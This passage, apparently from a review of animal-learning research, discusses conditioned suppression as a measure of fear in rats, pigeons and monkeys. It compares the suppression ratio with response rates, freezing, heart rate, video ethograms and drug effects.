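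Lyon (1965), in *A Note on Response Rate and Conditioned Suppression*, had reached the opposite conclusion about speed. He got three pigeons to peck faster on one schedule by making the alternate schedule more demanding, and found that their suppression did not change. But Blackman points out that the birds had already stopped pecking completely during the signal when the experiment began, so it could not have detected an increase in suppression.

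Nevin and Grace's account is harder to reconcile with Blackman's. They hold that resistance to disruption depends on how much reward the situation provides, not on how fast the animal responds. In one of their main examples, pigeons that received extra free food pecked more slowly than usual, but their pecking held up better when the experimenters fed them beforehand or stopped the food. The extra food explains that result well, but a difference in reward cannot explain why Blackman's rat resisted the tone so much better on the slow schedule, because both schedules provided the same reward. Something other than speed itself may be responsible. Blackman's rats pressed slowly because only slow pressing was rewarded, and pressing at a measured pace may be a different kind of activity from pressing quickly, disrupted in different ways.

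### When a warning signal speeds pressing up

Blackman found support for that idea in rats that had to wait at least 15 seconds between presses to earn food, and lost the reward if they pressed too soon. When a signal ended with a mild shock of 0.2 milliamperes, the rats pressed more often than usual during it. With stronger shocks they pressed less, as rats do on other schedules. The mild-shock signal reduced pressing when the same rats worked on a schedule that produced faster pressing.

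On the scale where 0.5 means no effect, the rats on the spaced schedule would have scored above 0.5 because they pressed too early during the signal. Rats on such schedules usually fill the wait with a fixed routine of other movements, which seems to help them time the next press. Blackman tentatively suggested that the signal disrupted this routine, though he had not formally measured the movements. A reader who knew only the score might have concluded instead that the rats did not mind the signal, or even liked it.

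An experiment with two levers gives some support to this explanation. Rats earned food by pressing one lever, waiting, and then pressing the other. During the warning signal they made fewer attempts. When the required wait was 5 seconds, their remaining attempts were as well timed as before. When it was 10 or 15 seconds, they more often pressed the second lever too soon, and they also pressed it without having touched the first. In one case the rat pressed the second lever more than normal while making fewer proper attempts, so counting only those presses would not have revealed the disruption.

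Not every experiment with spaced pressing has found an increase. *Basic Laws of Learning* (Logan, 2000), an index of conditioning experiments, lists one from 1964 in which rats on such a schedule stopped pressing completely. That fits Blackman's results if the shock was strong. A mild warning can raise or lower the ratio depending on the task, so researchers who use the ratio to measure fear need a task on which disruption reliably reduces pressing.

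### Whether the fear differs or the resistance

Hoffman observed in 1969 that comparing ratios across tasks assumes that a given signal reduces responding by the same proportion however fast the animal was responding. Blackman's experiments show that this is false. He saw two ways to interpret the differences. The ratio may accurately measure the learned reaction, in which case the same tone and shock produce a stronger reaction in a rat that is pressing quickly. Or the reaction may be the same on every schedule, and some kinds of behavior may withstand it better.

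A simplified version of Nevin and Grace's measure of resistance shows why the ratio cannot decide the matter. They take the logarithm of A/B, and treat behavior as more resistant if a given disturbance lowers that logarithm less. Let F be the strength of the fear and R the resistance of the behavior, and suppose that

log(A/B) = −F/R

For Blackman's rat, the base-10 logarithm of A/B is about −1.40 on the fast schedule and −0.22 on the slow one, so F/R was about six times as large on the fast schedule. The rat may have been six times as afraid on the fast schedule, or its slow pressing may have been six times as resistant, or both may have changed. The formula is only an illustration, but the problem does not depend on its exact form, because one measurement cannot determine two unknown quantities.

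Some of the experiments favor the view that behaviors differ in how well they resist interruption by fear. Lyon's pigeons had to peck 150 times for food. They stopped pecking if the signal came on after 10 pecks but carried on if it came on after 100, although they had learned the same thing about the signal in both cases. Blackman's 36 rats had all learned about the noise in the same way before their schedules differed. Neither result is conclusive. A pigeon might feel less afraid when food is near, and the rats might have lost their fear at different speeds because they were doing different things while they heard the noise without shock.

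Experiments that measure two behaviors in the same animal also suggest that suppression depends on the behavior being interrupted. Logan lists one in which Brady found that a signal suppressed responding for food or water but not responding for electrical stimulation of the brain, which animals will work hard to get. Later experiments on brain stimulation gave mixed results, and some found complete suppression. A 1971 experiment, also listed in the index, casts more doubt on using suppression to rank individual rats by their fear. The rats suppressed lever pressing more than licking, and the two scores were only weakly correlated, so the rats that looked most afraid when pressing the lever were often not the ones that looked most afraid when licking.

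To decide between the two interpretations, researchers would need to record an independent sign of fear, such as heart rate, while the same signal interrupts different tasks. If that sign stayed the same across tasks while the suppression ratio changed, it would suggest that the tasks differ in their resistance to suppression.

### Reporting the rates as well as the ratio

The ratio also does not show which of its two parts has changed. A rat that presses 40 times in the control period and 10 times during the signal scores 0.20. If it later presses 20 times during the signal, the ratio rises to 0.33 because the signal has lost some of its effect. The ratio also rises to 0.33 if the rat still presses 10 times during the signal but only 20 times in the control period. The distinction is especially important with drugs, which can change the baseline by themselves.

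Blackman therefore recommended that researchers report the actual response rates with and without the signal, and complained that many gave only ratios. Some later researchers do report both rates and ratios. *Modulation of instrumental responding by a conditioned threat stimulus*, for example, gives rats' presses per minute beside their suppression ratios. The rates show that pressing fell during the tone paired with shock but not during a new tone.

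Even these rates are averages over the whole signal. Hendry and Van Toller found in 1965 that animals that at first stopped pressing throughout the signal later stopped only in its second half, as the shock approached. They sometimes pressed faster than normal in the first half. A moderate overall rate could therefore come from an animal that was mildly disturbed throughout or from one that pressed rapidly for half the signal and then stopped, so it also helps to record when the presses occurred.

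## Competing explanations of why the animal stops

A rat might stop pressing during a warning signal because it is doing something else, because it no longer wants the food, or because it has learned that pressing brings shock. Blackman treats these as the three main explanations of conditioned suppression and admits that they are hard to distinguish. The meaning of the suppression ratio depends on which one is correct. Fear could make a rat crouch or lose its appetite, so under the first two explanations the ratio would measure fear indirectly. Under the third, it would measure what the rat has learned about pressing the lever.

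### Another response gets in the way

Kamin wrote in 1965 that most researchers took the first explanation for granted. On this view, shock makes a rat react in certain ways, the signal comes to produce similar reactions, and these keep the rat from pressing. Defending this view requires identifying the reaction and explaining why it prevents pressing. In early sessions rats often defecate, urinate, raise their fur and freeze during the signal, but only freezing would obviously keep a rat from the lever. Millenson and de Villiers thought, from informal observation, that such signs faded over further sessions while the suppression continued. Changes in heart rate and blood pressure do not follow the suppression closely either.

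Explaining the stopping by a competing response can easily become circular. Dunham (1971) complained that researchers on punishment usually inferred the competing response from the absence of the punished one, then used it to explain that absence. Dunham asked them to measure the competing response separately. Even then, they could not conclude that it caused the stopping, because fear may make a rat both freeze and stop pressing.

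The schedule experiments also count against a purely physical obstruction. Blackman's rats pressed at about the same rate on two schedules but suppressed more on the one that delivered food less often. Crouching should interfere with pressing equally on both schedules. A defender could plausibly reply that crouching and pressing compete, and that rats are more likely to keep pressing when it produces food more often. But suppression would then depend on how much the rat wants the food as well as on what its body is doing.

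### The signal lowers the motivation for food

Estes came to favor an explanation based on motivation. In his 1969 version, hunger strengthens food-getting behavior by supplying "amplifier elements". A signal that has preceded shock comes to cut off part of this supply, so the rat presses less, though it still knows just as well how to get food. Millenson suggested more simply in 1971 that the rat's hunger might be suspended during the signal, and that food and every other reward would temporarily lose their value.

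If this explanation is right, a signal should suppress weakly motivated behavior more than strongly motivated behavior. Millenson and de Villiers tested this in 1972 with rats whose pressing produced food about once a minute on average. They tested the rats twice a day, first after nine hours without food and then after a free meal of 8 to 15 grams. In both tests, a signal of varying length ended with an unavoidable shock, which they varied between 0.1 and 0.5 milliamperes.

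When hungry, the rats pressed faster without the signal and lost more presses during it. But at every strength of shock, they lost a larger proportion of their normal pressing when fed. The difference was clearest with the weakest shocks, because the stronger ones nearly stopped the rats in both tests. Slower pressing cannot explain the fed rats' larger proportional loss, because Blackman had found that a warning signal usually suppresses slow pressing less than fast pressing. A smaller doubt is that the fed test always came second, after the rats had been through one session of shocks that day.

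The fed rats lost fewer presses than the hungry rats but a larger share of their presses. With invented numbers, a hungry rat might go from 30 presses a minute to 18, and a fed rat from 10 to 3. This result does not fit the simplest versions of the theory, in which pressing is proportional to motivation. If the signal removed a fixed amount of motivation, both groups would lose the same number of presses, and if it removed a fixed fraction, they would lose the same share. The theory therefore needs another rule for how much motivation a signal removes.

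The competing-response theory can also explain the result. Even if the signal produces a crouch of fixed strength and does not change hunger, the crouch should interrupt food-seeking more easily when hunger is weak than when it is strong.

A second experiment by Millenson and de Villiers is stronger evidence against the competing-response theory. Rats could press one lever for 1.5 seconds of access to milk or another for 4.5 seconds, and they somewhat preferred the second. During the warning signal they pressed both levers less, but the preference grew stronger because pressing for the small reward fell by a larger proportion. The signal and the rat's appetite were the same for both levers, and only the reward differed. A rat that crouched for half the signal and behaved normally for the rest would lose half its presses on each lever, and its preference would not change. The experiment does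 not prove that the signal reduced the rat's hunger, though, because a frightened rat that manages only a few presses might make them on the better lever.

Suppression doesn't seem to require ordinary hunger. In one of the experiments in *Modulation of instrumental responding by a conditioned threat stimulus*, rats that had never been deprived of food or water licked a spout for sugar water, and a tone that had preceded shock still suppressed the licking. The tone could not have worked by reducing hunger, because the rats were not hungry. Millenson's broader claim that rewards lose their value would explain the result, but it is harder to test.

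The main danger for the motivational theory is again circular reasoning. A theorist can call a behavior weakly motivated if a signal easily suppresses it, and strongly motivated if it resists. Some of these descriptions sound reasonable. Lyon found that pigeons that had to peck 150 times for food were easiest to stop just after a reward, when they plausibly had little motivation to peck. But Millenson and de Villiers also proposed that fast pressing is weakly motivated, and the main reason to think so was that signals suppress it.

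To test the theory with a measure of motivation other than suppression, Blackman turned to an experiment in which Fantino let animals choose between schedules. The animals preferred earning food at their own pace to having to respond quickly, which suggests that compulsory speed does weaken motivation, as the theory requires. However, they also preferred their own pace to having to respond slowly. If the theory were right, slow responding would therefore be easier to suppress than unpaced responding, but it is harder.

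### Shocks that happened to follow a press

A rat that is still pressing when the signal ends will sometimes get the shock just after a press, and so might learn that pressing during the signal is dangerous. Gottwald found some support for this in 1967: the amount of suppression on one trial depended on how close in time the shock had come to a response on the previous trial.

Accidental punishment cannot be the main cause, because suppression develops without it. Rescorla's rats showed suppression even though they had learned about the tone in chambers without a lever, and Hoffman and Barrett found the same in pigeons in 1971 after similar training.

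Punishment and conditioned suppression can also occur without each other. Annau's weakest shock reduced pressing when it was given as punishment, but not when it merely followed a noise. Orme-Johnson and Yarczower found the reverse in pigeons in 1974. Some of their birds received shocks for pecking during a signal, while others received the same number of shocks regardless of what they did. The shocks suppressed pecking only in the second group. The signal also came to discourage responses that produced it, but only in that group. If accidental punishment caused suppression, deliberate punishment should have worked at least as well.

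Lyon argued in 1968 that conditioned suppression and punishment are points on a continuum. Blackman thought this was difficult to refute, partly because an animal that stops responding reduces its shocks under punishment but not under conditioned suppression. An experiment that measures both Pavlovian and instrumental learning in the same animals avoids some of the difficulty.

Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, used 48 rats to separate fear of a signal from learning which action led to shock. Each rat had two levers, and pressing either one earned food about every thirty seconds. About once a minute, a press on one lever also turned on a ten-second signal that ended with a shock. Pressing the other lever occasionally turned on a harmless signal. If a rat avoided the punished lever when no signal was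 on, it had learned which action led to shock. If it pressed both levers less while the dangerous signal was on, it feared the signal. Each of the six daily sessions provided both measures.

Learning to avoid the punished lever and learning to fear the signal were largely unrelated. A cluster analysis put 15 rats in a group that clearly avoided the punished lever and 33 in a group that did not. The second group pressed both levers somewhat less, as if the shocks did not depend on which lever they pressed. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how much the signal suppressed their pressing. Across all the rats, the only significant correlation between punishment and fear was on the first day, and it was negative.

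Unreliable measurement probably does not explain the weak correlation, since each measure was fairly stable from day to day. The experimenters raised the shock for rats that kept pressing between signals, which could have hidden a weaker fear in the second cluster, but the strength of the shock did not predict either measure on the last day. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues suspect that so many rats failed to learn about the lever because so few presses led to shock. More frequent punishment might have produced more learning, but the accidental-punishment theory would still not explain why the rats that had learned nothing about the lever suppressed as much during the signal as the ones that had.

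### Signals for free food

In 1969 Azrin and Hake replaced the shock with a reward. Their rats pressed a lever for food or water, and occasionally a short signal ended with a free delivery of food, water or electrical stimulation of a rewarding part of the brain. The rats pressed less during the signal. This generally happened whichever combination of rewards Azrin and Hake used, so the free reward did not have to be the same as the one the rat was working for. Other researchers soon found that signals for food suppressed behavior in rats and monkeys too.

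An observer who saw only the lever presses could not tell these rats from rats waiting for a shock. Rats waiting for a shock may still be afraid, but suppression alone does not show that they are. Skinner's definition still holds because it also included the animal's history, which nobody can infer from the suppression ratio.

The motivational theory had trouble explaining why a signal for free food slowed pressing. In 1967 Rescorla and Solomon had predicted that such a signal would add to the motivation for food and so make an animal press faster. Estes's account explains how a shock signal blocks hunger, but not why a food signal would do so. The punishment theory does not cover procedures without shocks. A parallel version could hold that the free food accidentally rewards whatever the rat was doing instead of pressing, but Blackman found the evidence for this weak.

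One explanation for suppression during a food signal is that the animal makes a competing response, leaving the lever to wait where the food will arrive. Meltzer and Brahlek found in 1970 that a 12-second food signal suppressed rats' pressing but a 120-second signal increased it. Waiting by the food cup would explain the difference, because it makes sense to wait there for 12 seconds but not for two minutes. However, most experimenters who looked for such approaches to the cup could not detect them.

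Pigeons provide better evidence for the reply, because their competing response is easy to count. They tend to peck at a light that regularly comes before food, even though pecking it doesn't produce the food. *Positive and Negative Conditioned Suppression In The Pigeon* (1976) describes four birds that pecked one key for food while a 12-second light occasionally signaled a free delivery. They pecked this key more when the light appeared on it, but when the light appeared on a second key, they pecked at the light and neglected the first key. In total they pecked far more than usual, so they had hardly lost interest in food. A record of the first key alone would have shown suppression only when the light was on the second. Counting the pecks at the light provided the independent measurement that Dunham had asked for, and the results support the competing-response theory, at least for pigeons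 and lights.

Azrin and Hake thought instead that a signal for any important event, good or bad, produces a general emotional state that disrupts whatever the animal is doing, and that suppression before a shock is one example. They said little about what this state was. If they were right, the suppression ratio would measure something closer to agitation than to fear, and a frightened rat and an eager one could have the same score for the same reason.

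Food signals and shock signals suppress responding under similar conditions. Smith found in 1974 that longer food signals suppressed pigeons' fast responding but not their slow responding, and in two of three birds fast responding was suppressed less when it earned more food. Kelly's monkeys responded less during a one-minute food signal on a schedule that rewarded them based on the number of responses, but more on a schedule that required them to wait between responses. Blackman had found that a signal for mild shock sped up rats' responding on a similar waiting schedule. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from the direction of the change what kind of event the animal expects.

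Other tests can separate the two kinds of signal. In Kamin's blocking experiments, rats learned little about a light when a noise that came with it already predicted the shock. *An appetitive conditioned stimulus enhances fear acquisition and impairs fear extinction* describes a 1977 experiment in which Dickinson paired a noise with food pellets, then presented it with a light before a shock. These rats learned to fear the light more than rats for which the noise had not predicted food. A standard explanation is that a shock is more surprising when the animal is expecting food. So although both signals can interrupt pressing, a food signal increases what an animal learns about a new danger and a shock signal reduces it. Miczek also found that a tranquilizer reduced suppression before a shock but not before food. Both findings are evidence against a single general state, which should have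 produced the same results with either signal.

### When the behavior itself prevents shock

According to the motivational theory, fear drives an animal that is working to avoid shock, so a signal that adds to the fear should make it work harder. Rescorla and Solomon relied on this argument, and several experiments had already found that avoidance sped up during a signal for an unavoidable shock.

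Campese, McCue and colleagues (2013), in *Development of an aversive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer task in rat*, produced the effect under more controlled conditions. They paired a tone with shock three times in one chamber. The rats then learned to avoid shocks in a different box with two compartments. Shocks came every five seconds unless the rat crossed to the other side, which delayed the next shock by thirty seconds. The researchers excluded rats that avoided poorly. Finally, they turned off the shocks and sounded the tone while the rats continued to cross between compartments.

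The rats crossed more often during the tone, but this depended on how fast they were already crossing. In one experiment the tone had no significant effect after 5 minutes without shocks, when the rats were probably crossing about as fast as they would go, or after 60 minutes, when they had almost stopped. It did increase crossing after 40 minutes. The tone did not speed up rats that had received it separately from the shock, so the effect required learning that the two went together. Unlike ordinary suppression, the effect did not depend much on how strong the shock had been.

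Rats trained to cross between compartments to avoid shock cross more during a shock signal, which is a serious problem for the idea that the signal automatically produces a response that blocks other behavior. *Modulation of instrumental responding by a conditioned threat stimulus* sharpens the problem by reporting the opposite effect when the same movement earned food. Rats that had learned to cross for pellets crossed less during a tone that had preceded shock. Neither the tone nor the act of crossing can explain this difference, because the groups differed in their reason for crossing. *Pavlovian Extinction and Recovery Effects in Aversive Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer* also reports that a shock signal produces very little freezing in a rat that is performing a trained avoidance response. A defender of the competing-response theory could say that there is then no freezing to interfere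 with the response, but would still have to explain why the signal produces so little freezing and why the rat speeds up.

Evidence against the motivational theory soon appeared too. From 1969 onward, several experimenters, including Blackman, reported that a signal for unavoidable shock could also suppress avoidance. Suppression tended to occur when the animal could tell the unavoidable shock from the avoidable ones, for example because it was stronger or weaker. It also occurred when stopping did not bring more shocks overall, either because the experimenter had suspended the avoidable shocks during the signal or because each response produced a period of safety that was long compared with the signal. According to the motivational theory, extra fear should have made these animals respond faster. A competing response could explain why they stopped, but not why others in similar experiments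 sped up.

Animals avoiding shock, like the food-rewarded rats of Stein, Sidman and Brady, were more likely to stop when they had little to lose by stopping. An animal that keeps going through a warning signal may therefore be as frightened as one that stops, but have more to lose by stopping.

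## Heart rate, freezing and video records compared with suppression

Researchers have looked for other signs of fear in the same animals to find out how closely suppression follows fear. They started with heart and skin responses, then looked at freezing, and more recently have used video of nearly everything the animals do.

### Heart rate, blood pressure and sweating

If fear both stops an animal pressing and changes its heart rate, the two effects should roughly correspond. Blackman describes a 1966 experiment in which de Toledo and Black recorded rats' heart rates during conditioned suppression. The rats' heart rates came to change during the signal, but these changes developed more slowly than the suppression of pressing, and were briefer and much more variable.

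Brady, Kelly and Plumlee reported a similar result with rhesus monkeys in 1969. They measured heart rate and systolic and diastolic blood pressure in each minute of a three-minute signal. The monkeys reliably suppressed their pressing before their heart rate or blood pressure changed consistently. Later, the measures still did not rise and fall together. In one monkey, heart rate changed less when suppression was greater, and the two blood pressure readings often went in different directions.

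Another result from this study is harder to explain as a delay. By about the sixteenth signal, one monkey was pressing almost normally in the first minute of the signal and nearly stopping for the other two. On some trials it pressed faster than usual in the first minute. Its pressing suggests that the signal hardly troubled it until the shock was near, but its heart rate and blood pressure did not follow this pattern.

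Brady and his colleagues concluded that the effects on pressing and on the body were causally independent, though no doubt related in complex ways. The order of events supports part of this, since a change in heart rate cannot have caused suppression that came before it. But a single state of fear could still affect both, with other influences acting on each. For example, a monkey that stops pressing is exerting itself less, which should slow its heart whatever the monkey feels. Still, if the two measures can disagree this much, researchers cannot use heart rate as the standard for checking the suppression ratio.

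Sweating agreed with suppression better. Sweat raises the skin's electrical conductance, and earlier experimenters had found that conductance rose in rats and mice during suppression. However, they had measured it through the bars of the cage floor, and a freezing rat may touch more bars or grip them harder, which also raises the reading. Young (1968), in *Changes in skin conductance, skin potential and the suppression of operant behaviour*, avoided this problem by taping electrodes to the hind feet of nine restrained rats, which could still press a lever with their front paws. The rats heard two three-minute sounds, only one of which ended with a shock. By the second day of conditioning, they had almost stopped pressing during the sound that ended with a shock but pressed normally during the other. Their skin conductance also rose during the sound that ended with a shock, and all nine rats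 showed this pattern. On average, both effects were largest on the fourth day and then declined slightly.

Young's result is evidence that suppression can accompany bodily arousal. But it comes from an easier test than the one Brady's monkeys failed, because Young averaged over whole signals and days, while Brady and his colleagues compared the measures minute by minute.

### Why freezing became the usual measure

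Conditioned suppression was the main measure of learned fear for several decades, but most rodent researchers now record freezing instead. Shumake and Monfils (2015), in *Assessing Fear Following Retrieval + Extinction Through Suppression of Baseline Reward Seeking*, give the practical reasons. A suppression experiment usually requires hungry or thirsty rats that have already learned to work for a reward, whereas an experimenter can measure freezing just by watching the animal. Measuring freezing is especially useful in brain research, because hunger and learning about food also affect the brain, and researchers using suppression would have to separate those effects from the effects of fear.

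Bouton and Bolles (1980) thought it curious that so few researchers recorded freezing directly. In *Conditioned fear assessed by freezing and by the suppression of three different baselines*, they tested whether freezing agreed with suppression. In their first experiment, 16 rats learned to press a bar for food. In a separate box, half of them then heard a tone 15 times, and each tone ended with a shock. The other half got each shock before the tone. Back at the bar, each rat heard the tone for one minute while an observer who did not know how it had been trained noted its behavior every three seconds.

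The rats that had learned that shock followed the tone had a mean suppression ratio of 0.07, compared with 0.41 for the others, and they froze much more. Across all the rats, the correlation between freezing and the ratio was −0.82 (negative because a low ratio means more suppression). Part of this correlation reflects the difference between the two groups, but it was −0.93 among the eight rats for which the tone had preceded shock. Freezing was also easy to score. A second observer, who had read the definitions only minutes before, produced almost identical results.

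Bouton and Bolles repeated the comparison with two other kinds of behavior. In one experiment, hungry and thirsty rats licked sugar water. When the tone came on, rats for which it had preceded shock took an average of 9.2 minutes to make another hundred licks, and the others took 2.4 minutes. In the other experiment there was no reward, and a light beam recorded how much the rats moved. Rats that froze more also licked less in the first experiment and moved less in the second.

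These correlations are a little less impressive than they look, because a rat cannot freeze and press at the same time, so more time freezing leaves less time for pressing, whatever the reason for either. In the experiment without a reward, rats that froze more moved less, which is nearly true by definition. Still, the rats that stopped pressing could have been grooming or exploring, but they were mostly freezing. This fits the theory that suppression results from a competing response. Bouton and Bolles cautioned that freezing and suppression might not agree where rats could respond to the danger in another way, such as by running away.

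They also saw an advantage in measuring freezing besides convenience. A suppression ratio records only what the animal is not doing, so it cannot help explain why a frightened animal does one thing rather than another.

### A treatment that reduced freezing but not suppression

The two measures disagreed when Shumake and Monfils tested rats that were not thirsty. They used a 10% sugar solution, which rats will drink just for its sweetness. They thought a very hungry or thirsty rat that resumes eating or drinking during a warning signal may still be afraid, but may have judged starvation or dehydration to be the greater danger. Drinking for pleasure also seemed closer to the activities that people with anxiety disorders often give up, which they enjoy but do not need to survive.

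Thirty-two rats received three pairings of a 20-second tone with a shock. When they heard the tone the next day, some froze a great deal and others very little, but none drank. Shumake and Monfils concluded that the rats that barely froze had nevertheless learned to fear the tone. This first test cannot show that, because the rats were not drinking before the tone either, perhaps because they were afraid of the whole chamber. Shumake and Monfils reported the percentage of time spent drinking instead of the usual suppression ratio, which would often have been undefined.

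Later sessions gave better evidence that freezing and suppression can differ. Over two days the rats heard the tone 36 times without shock. They gradually began to drink again, but almost entirely between the tones. Freezing declined much more readily. A researcher who measured only freezing might have concluded that the tone had lost most of its effect, when it still stopped nearly every rat from drinking sugar water.

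That doesn't necessarily mean the rats were still very afraid. A rat that isn't thirsty loses almost nothing by waiting 20 seconds for a drink. Drinking for pleasure may be a sensitive measure because even slight caution stops it.

The study mainly tested a treatment meant to weaken fear memories. The treatment is based on the idea that recalling a memory leaves it open to change for a while, so what the animal learns next can alter it. On each of the two days, half of the rats heard the tone once, spent an hour in their home cages, and then heard it 17 more times. The other rats had the same break but heard all 18 tones after it. Shumake and Monfils then gave all the rats two shocks without the tone, which often brings back a fear that had faded. The next day the treated rats froze less to the tone than the others did, as in earlier work, but the groups did not differ in their drinking.

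Shumake and Monfils offer two explanations for why the treatment reduced freezing but not suppression. Some fear may have survived the treatment, too little to make the rats freeze but enough to stop them drinking. Or the treatment may affect only the brain circuits behind freezing, which is plausible because some brain lesions also reduce freezing without reducing suppression. The test may also have missed a benefit of the treatment, since it had little chance of detecting one. After the two shocks, 13 of the 16 rats in each group had stopped drinking before the tone sounded, so the tone could hardly reduce their drinking any further.

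### Video of rats during a shock signal

A frightened rat might do more than freeze. In *A fear conditioned cue orchestrates a suite of behaviors in rats*, Chu, Gordon and colleagues (2024) filmed rats poking their noses into a wall port for food while three ten-second sounds played from time to time. Shock always followed the danger sound, followed the uncertain sound a quarter of the time, and never followed the safe sound. Cameras took five pictures a second, and observers who did not know which sound was playing sorted 86,400 of the pictures into nine kinds of behavior.

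By the sixteenth and last session, the danger sound kept rats away from the port and the food cup. It also made them freeze, most often at the beginning of the sound, and run across the chamber, jump, and rear up on their hind legs, mostly in the last five seconds, when the shock was near. According to a theory that Chu and colleagues discuss, rats react to predators in a similar order. They freeze when they have noticed a predator at a distance, then run or jump when it is about to strike.

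Chu and colleagues found no significant correlation between freezing and the drop in time rats spent at the port or the cup, in either half of the signal. With 24 rats, only a correlation stronger than about 0.4 would have been significant, so they may have missed a modest link. But the near-perfect relation that Bouton and Bolles found was clearly absent. Bouton and Bolles had given their rats stronger shocks in a bare box with no food, and those conditions encourage freezing. Chu and colleagues note that freezing often takes up more than 80% of the signal in studies where rats have nothing else to do.

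Males appeared more afraid than females when fear was measured by freezing, but less afraid when it was measured by the suppression ratio. Males kept freezing until the end of the danger sound, while females froze mainly in the first half. Females suppressed more to all three sounds, but they also poked less to begin with, which complicates the comparison. A second experiment found no sex difference in suppression.

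The uncertain sound clearly reduced nose poking, but the rats still spent about as much time as usual around the port and the food cup. So two signals can both suppress a response even when only one of them drives the animal away from its food.

In the second experiment, Chu and colleagues trained 16 more rats with only the danger and safe sounds, then tested them without shocks, once with the port and food cup in place and once with them removed. In both tests, the danger sound made the rats run, most of all just after it ended, around the time the shock would have come. The rats froze more when the food equipment was missing. A rewarding task therefore seems to change how an animal shows fear, as well as providing behavior to count.

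The records show much more of what the rats did than a count of nose pokes does, but observers could not assign 40–50% of the pictures to any of the nine behaviors. Often the rat had its back to the camera or was doing something else, such as sniffing or turning.

### Telling conditioned rats from the others

Chu's rats had received 96 shocks by the end, far more than in most studies of freezing, so their running and jumping might have come from unusually long training. Other researchers had argued that running during a shock signal is mostly a reaction to a sudden noise and has little to do with learning. Williams, Chu and colleagues (2025) addressed both doubts with a simpler experiment in *Ethograms predict visual fear conditioning status in rats*. (An ethogram is a record of everything an animal does, sorted into categories.) The signal was a ten-second light, and each of 64 rats received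 only eight lights and eight shocks over two days. Half of the rats received the shock as the light went out, while the other half received lights and shocks more than five minutes apart. The shocks were 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 or 0.50 milliamperes, with eight paired and eight unpaired rats at each strength.

The two weaker shocks did not produce conditioned suppression. With the two stronger ones, the paired rats came to poke much less during the light than the unpaired rats. The difference was reliable from the fourth pairing with the strongest shock, but only on the seventh with the next strongest. The next day, the light came on four times without shock, and the paired rats still suppressed their poking.

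Six observers then scored 22,272 pictures of the 32 rats in the stronger-shock groups, using twelve categories. During the light, the paired rats froze and ran more, reared less and spent less time at the food cup. The unpaired rats reared and climbed toward the light, apparently to investigate it. When the light first came on without shock, the paired rats' extra freezing lasted longer than their extra running, but the running made up a larger share of behavior while it lasted. An earlier version of the paper, *Ethograms reveal a fear conditioned visual cue to organize diverse behaviors* (2024), reports that freezing made up less than about 5% of all behavior in the session without shocks. It also cites a study in which lights suppressed behavior as much as sounds did but produced little freezing. A laboratory that measured only freezing to a light could easily underestimate what its rats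 had learned.

Williams and colleagues next asked whether they could tell from the video alone which rats had been conditioned. Guessing would be right half the time. They used a statistical method that learns to separate two groups by weighting each piece of data. They fitted it to nine-tenths of the sessions and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested every session.

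| Behavior used | Correct during the light | Correct just after the light |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve categories | 77% | 74% |
| Freezing and stretching | 71% | 54% |
| Running and backing away | 58% | 71% |
| Rearing, climbing and jumping | 64% | 64% |
| At the port or food cup | 62% | 54% |

The method was right 83% of the time when it used all the categories and the whole recording, including the five seconds before the light. Scrambling the order of the pictures made no difference, so accuracy depended on how much of each behavior occurred, not when. When the method used only the five seconds before the light, it did no better than guessing. This suggests that it was not simply distinguishing individual rats by their habits, which was a concern because each rat contributed two sessions.

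Williams and colleagues conclude that measuring any single behavior, including freezing, misses information about what a rat has learned. The table supports this, though less firmly than their statistics suggest. They report very small probabilities that the differences arose by chance, but they got these by running the method a hundred times on the same 64 sessions, not by testing more rats. During the light, the advantage of all twelve categories over freezing and stretching is about three sessions.

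Williams and colleagues did not try sorting the rats by suppression ratio. Bouton and Bolles used a formula that rates, from 0 to 1, how closely a measure follows the group an animal belongs to. In their bar-pressing experiment, the suppression ratio scored 0.76 and freezing scored 0.65. The suppression ratios from Williams and colleagues' session without shocks score about 0.93 on the same formula, after allowing for sex and shock strength. The suppression ratio, which came from an automatic count of nose pokes, may therefore have separated the groups at least as well as thousands of hand-scored pictures did.

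The suppression ratio may be sensitive because conditioned rats can react in several ways. One rat might freeze, another run along the wall, and a third jump. Each may score low on any one behavior in the video record, but all three stop poking. The ratio therefore captures all of these reactions, and the experimenter doesn't have to know in advance what form they will take.

Suppression also counts reactions that have nothing to do with fear. In the groups with the two weaker shocks, the light reduced poking most when it was new, before the rats had received any shocks, and the effect faded in the same way whether or not shock later followed the light. Those rats had probably stopped to look at the light. A count of nose pokes cannot distinguish a rat that has left the port to inspect a light from one that has left to escape a shock, although the difference is often visible on video.

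## Drugs and brain lesions

Researchers have used drugs and brain lesions to try to change a rat's fear and see whether suppression changes with it, because cameras can record what a rat does instead of pressing but not whether fear made it stop. If suppression measures fear, a drug that calms anxious people should make a rat press more during the warning signal, and damage to brain areas that fear depends on should make it press at its usual rate. But drugs and surgery may also affect hunger, movement, hearing or memory, any of which can change how often a rat presses.

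### Early drug tests

Conditioned suppression appealed to drug researchers partly because it has a built-in check for side effects. The rat presses between signals as well as during them, so a drug that only makes it sluggish should slow its pressing in both periods. Blackman takes this point from a 1974 review by Millenson and Leslie, who saw other advantages too. Sessions can last long enough for researchers to follow a drug as it takes effect and wears off. If the shock is mild, the rat keeps pressing a little during the signal, so a drug can increase or reduce the suppression.

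In 1956 Brady gave rats reserpine, a tranquilizer, and amphetamine, a stimulant. Reserpine slowed their pressing overall, but they pressed more during the signal than on days when they received only salt water. Amphetamine made them press faster overall but less during the signal. Brady concluded that reserpine had weakened the conditioned emotional response and amphetamine had strengthened it, and that the changes in overall pressing were side effects.

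However, the side effects might explain the whole result. Since a warning signal usually suppresses fast pressing more than slow pressing, amphetamine may have increased suppression just by speeding up baseline pressing. The drug also reduces appetite, which makes pressing easier to suppress. Blackman discusses these problems for amphetamine, but the argument about speed applies equally to reserpine, which slowed baseline pressing.

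Later results were inconsistent. In 1963 Appel found that a dose of reserpine that reliably reduced suppression with a 0.8-milliampere shock had no consistent effect with a 1.0-milliampere shock. A drug may well be too weak to overcome a stronger fear, but a laboratory that chose the slightly stronger shock could have concluded that reserpine did not work.

Researchers also drew opposite conclusions from similar data. Kinnard, Aceto and Buckley concluded in 1962 that conditioned suppression was not a model of anxiety, since the drugs had no clear effect on it. Ray obtained essentially the same results in 1964 but concluded that suppression was a model of anxiety, and that tranquilizers therefore had no specific effect on anxiety. The drug results alone cannot show which conclusion is right, because the first assumes that the drugs reduce anxiety and the second assumes that suppression measures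 it.

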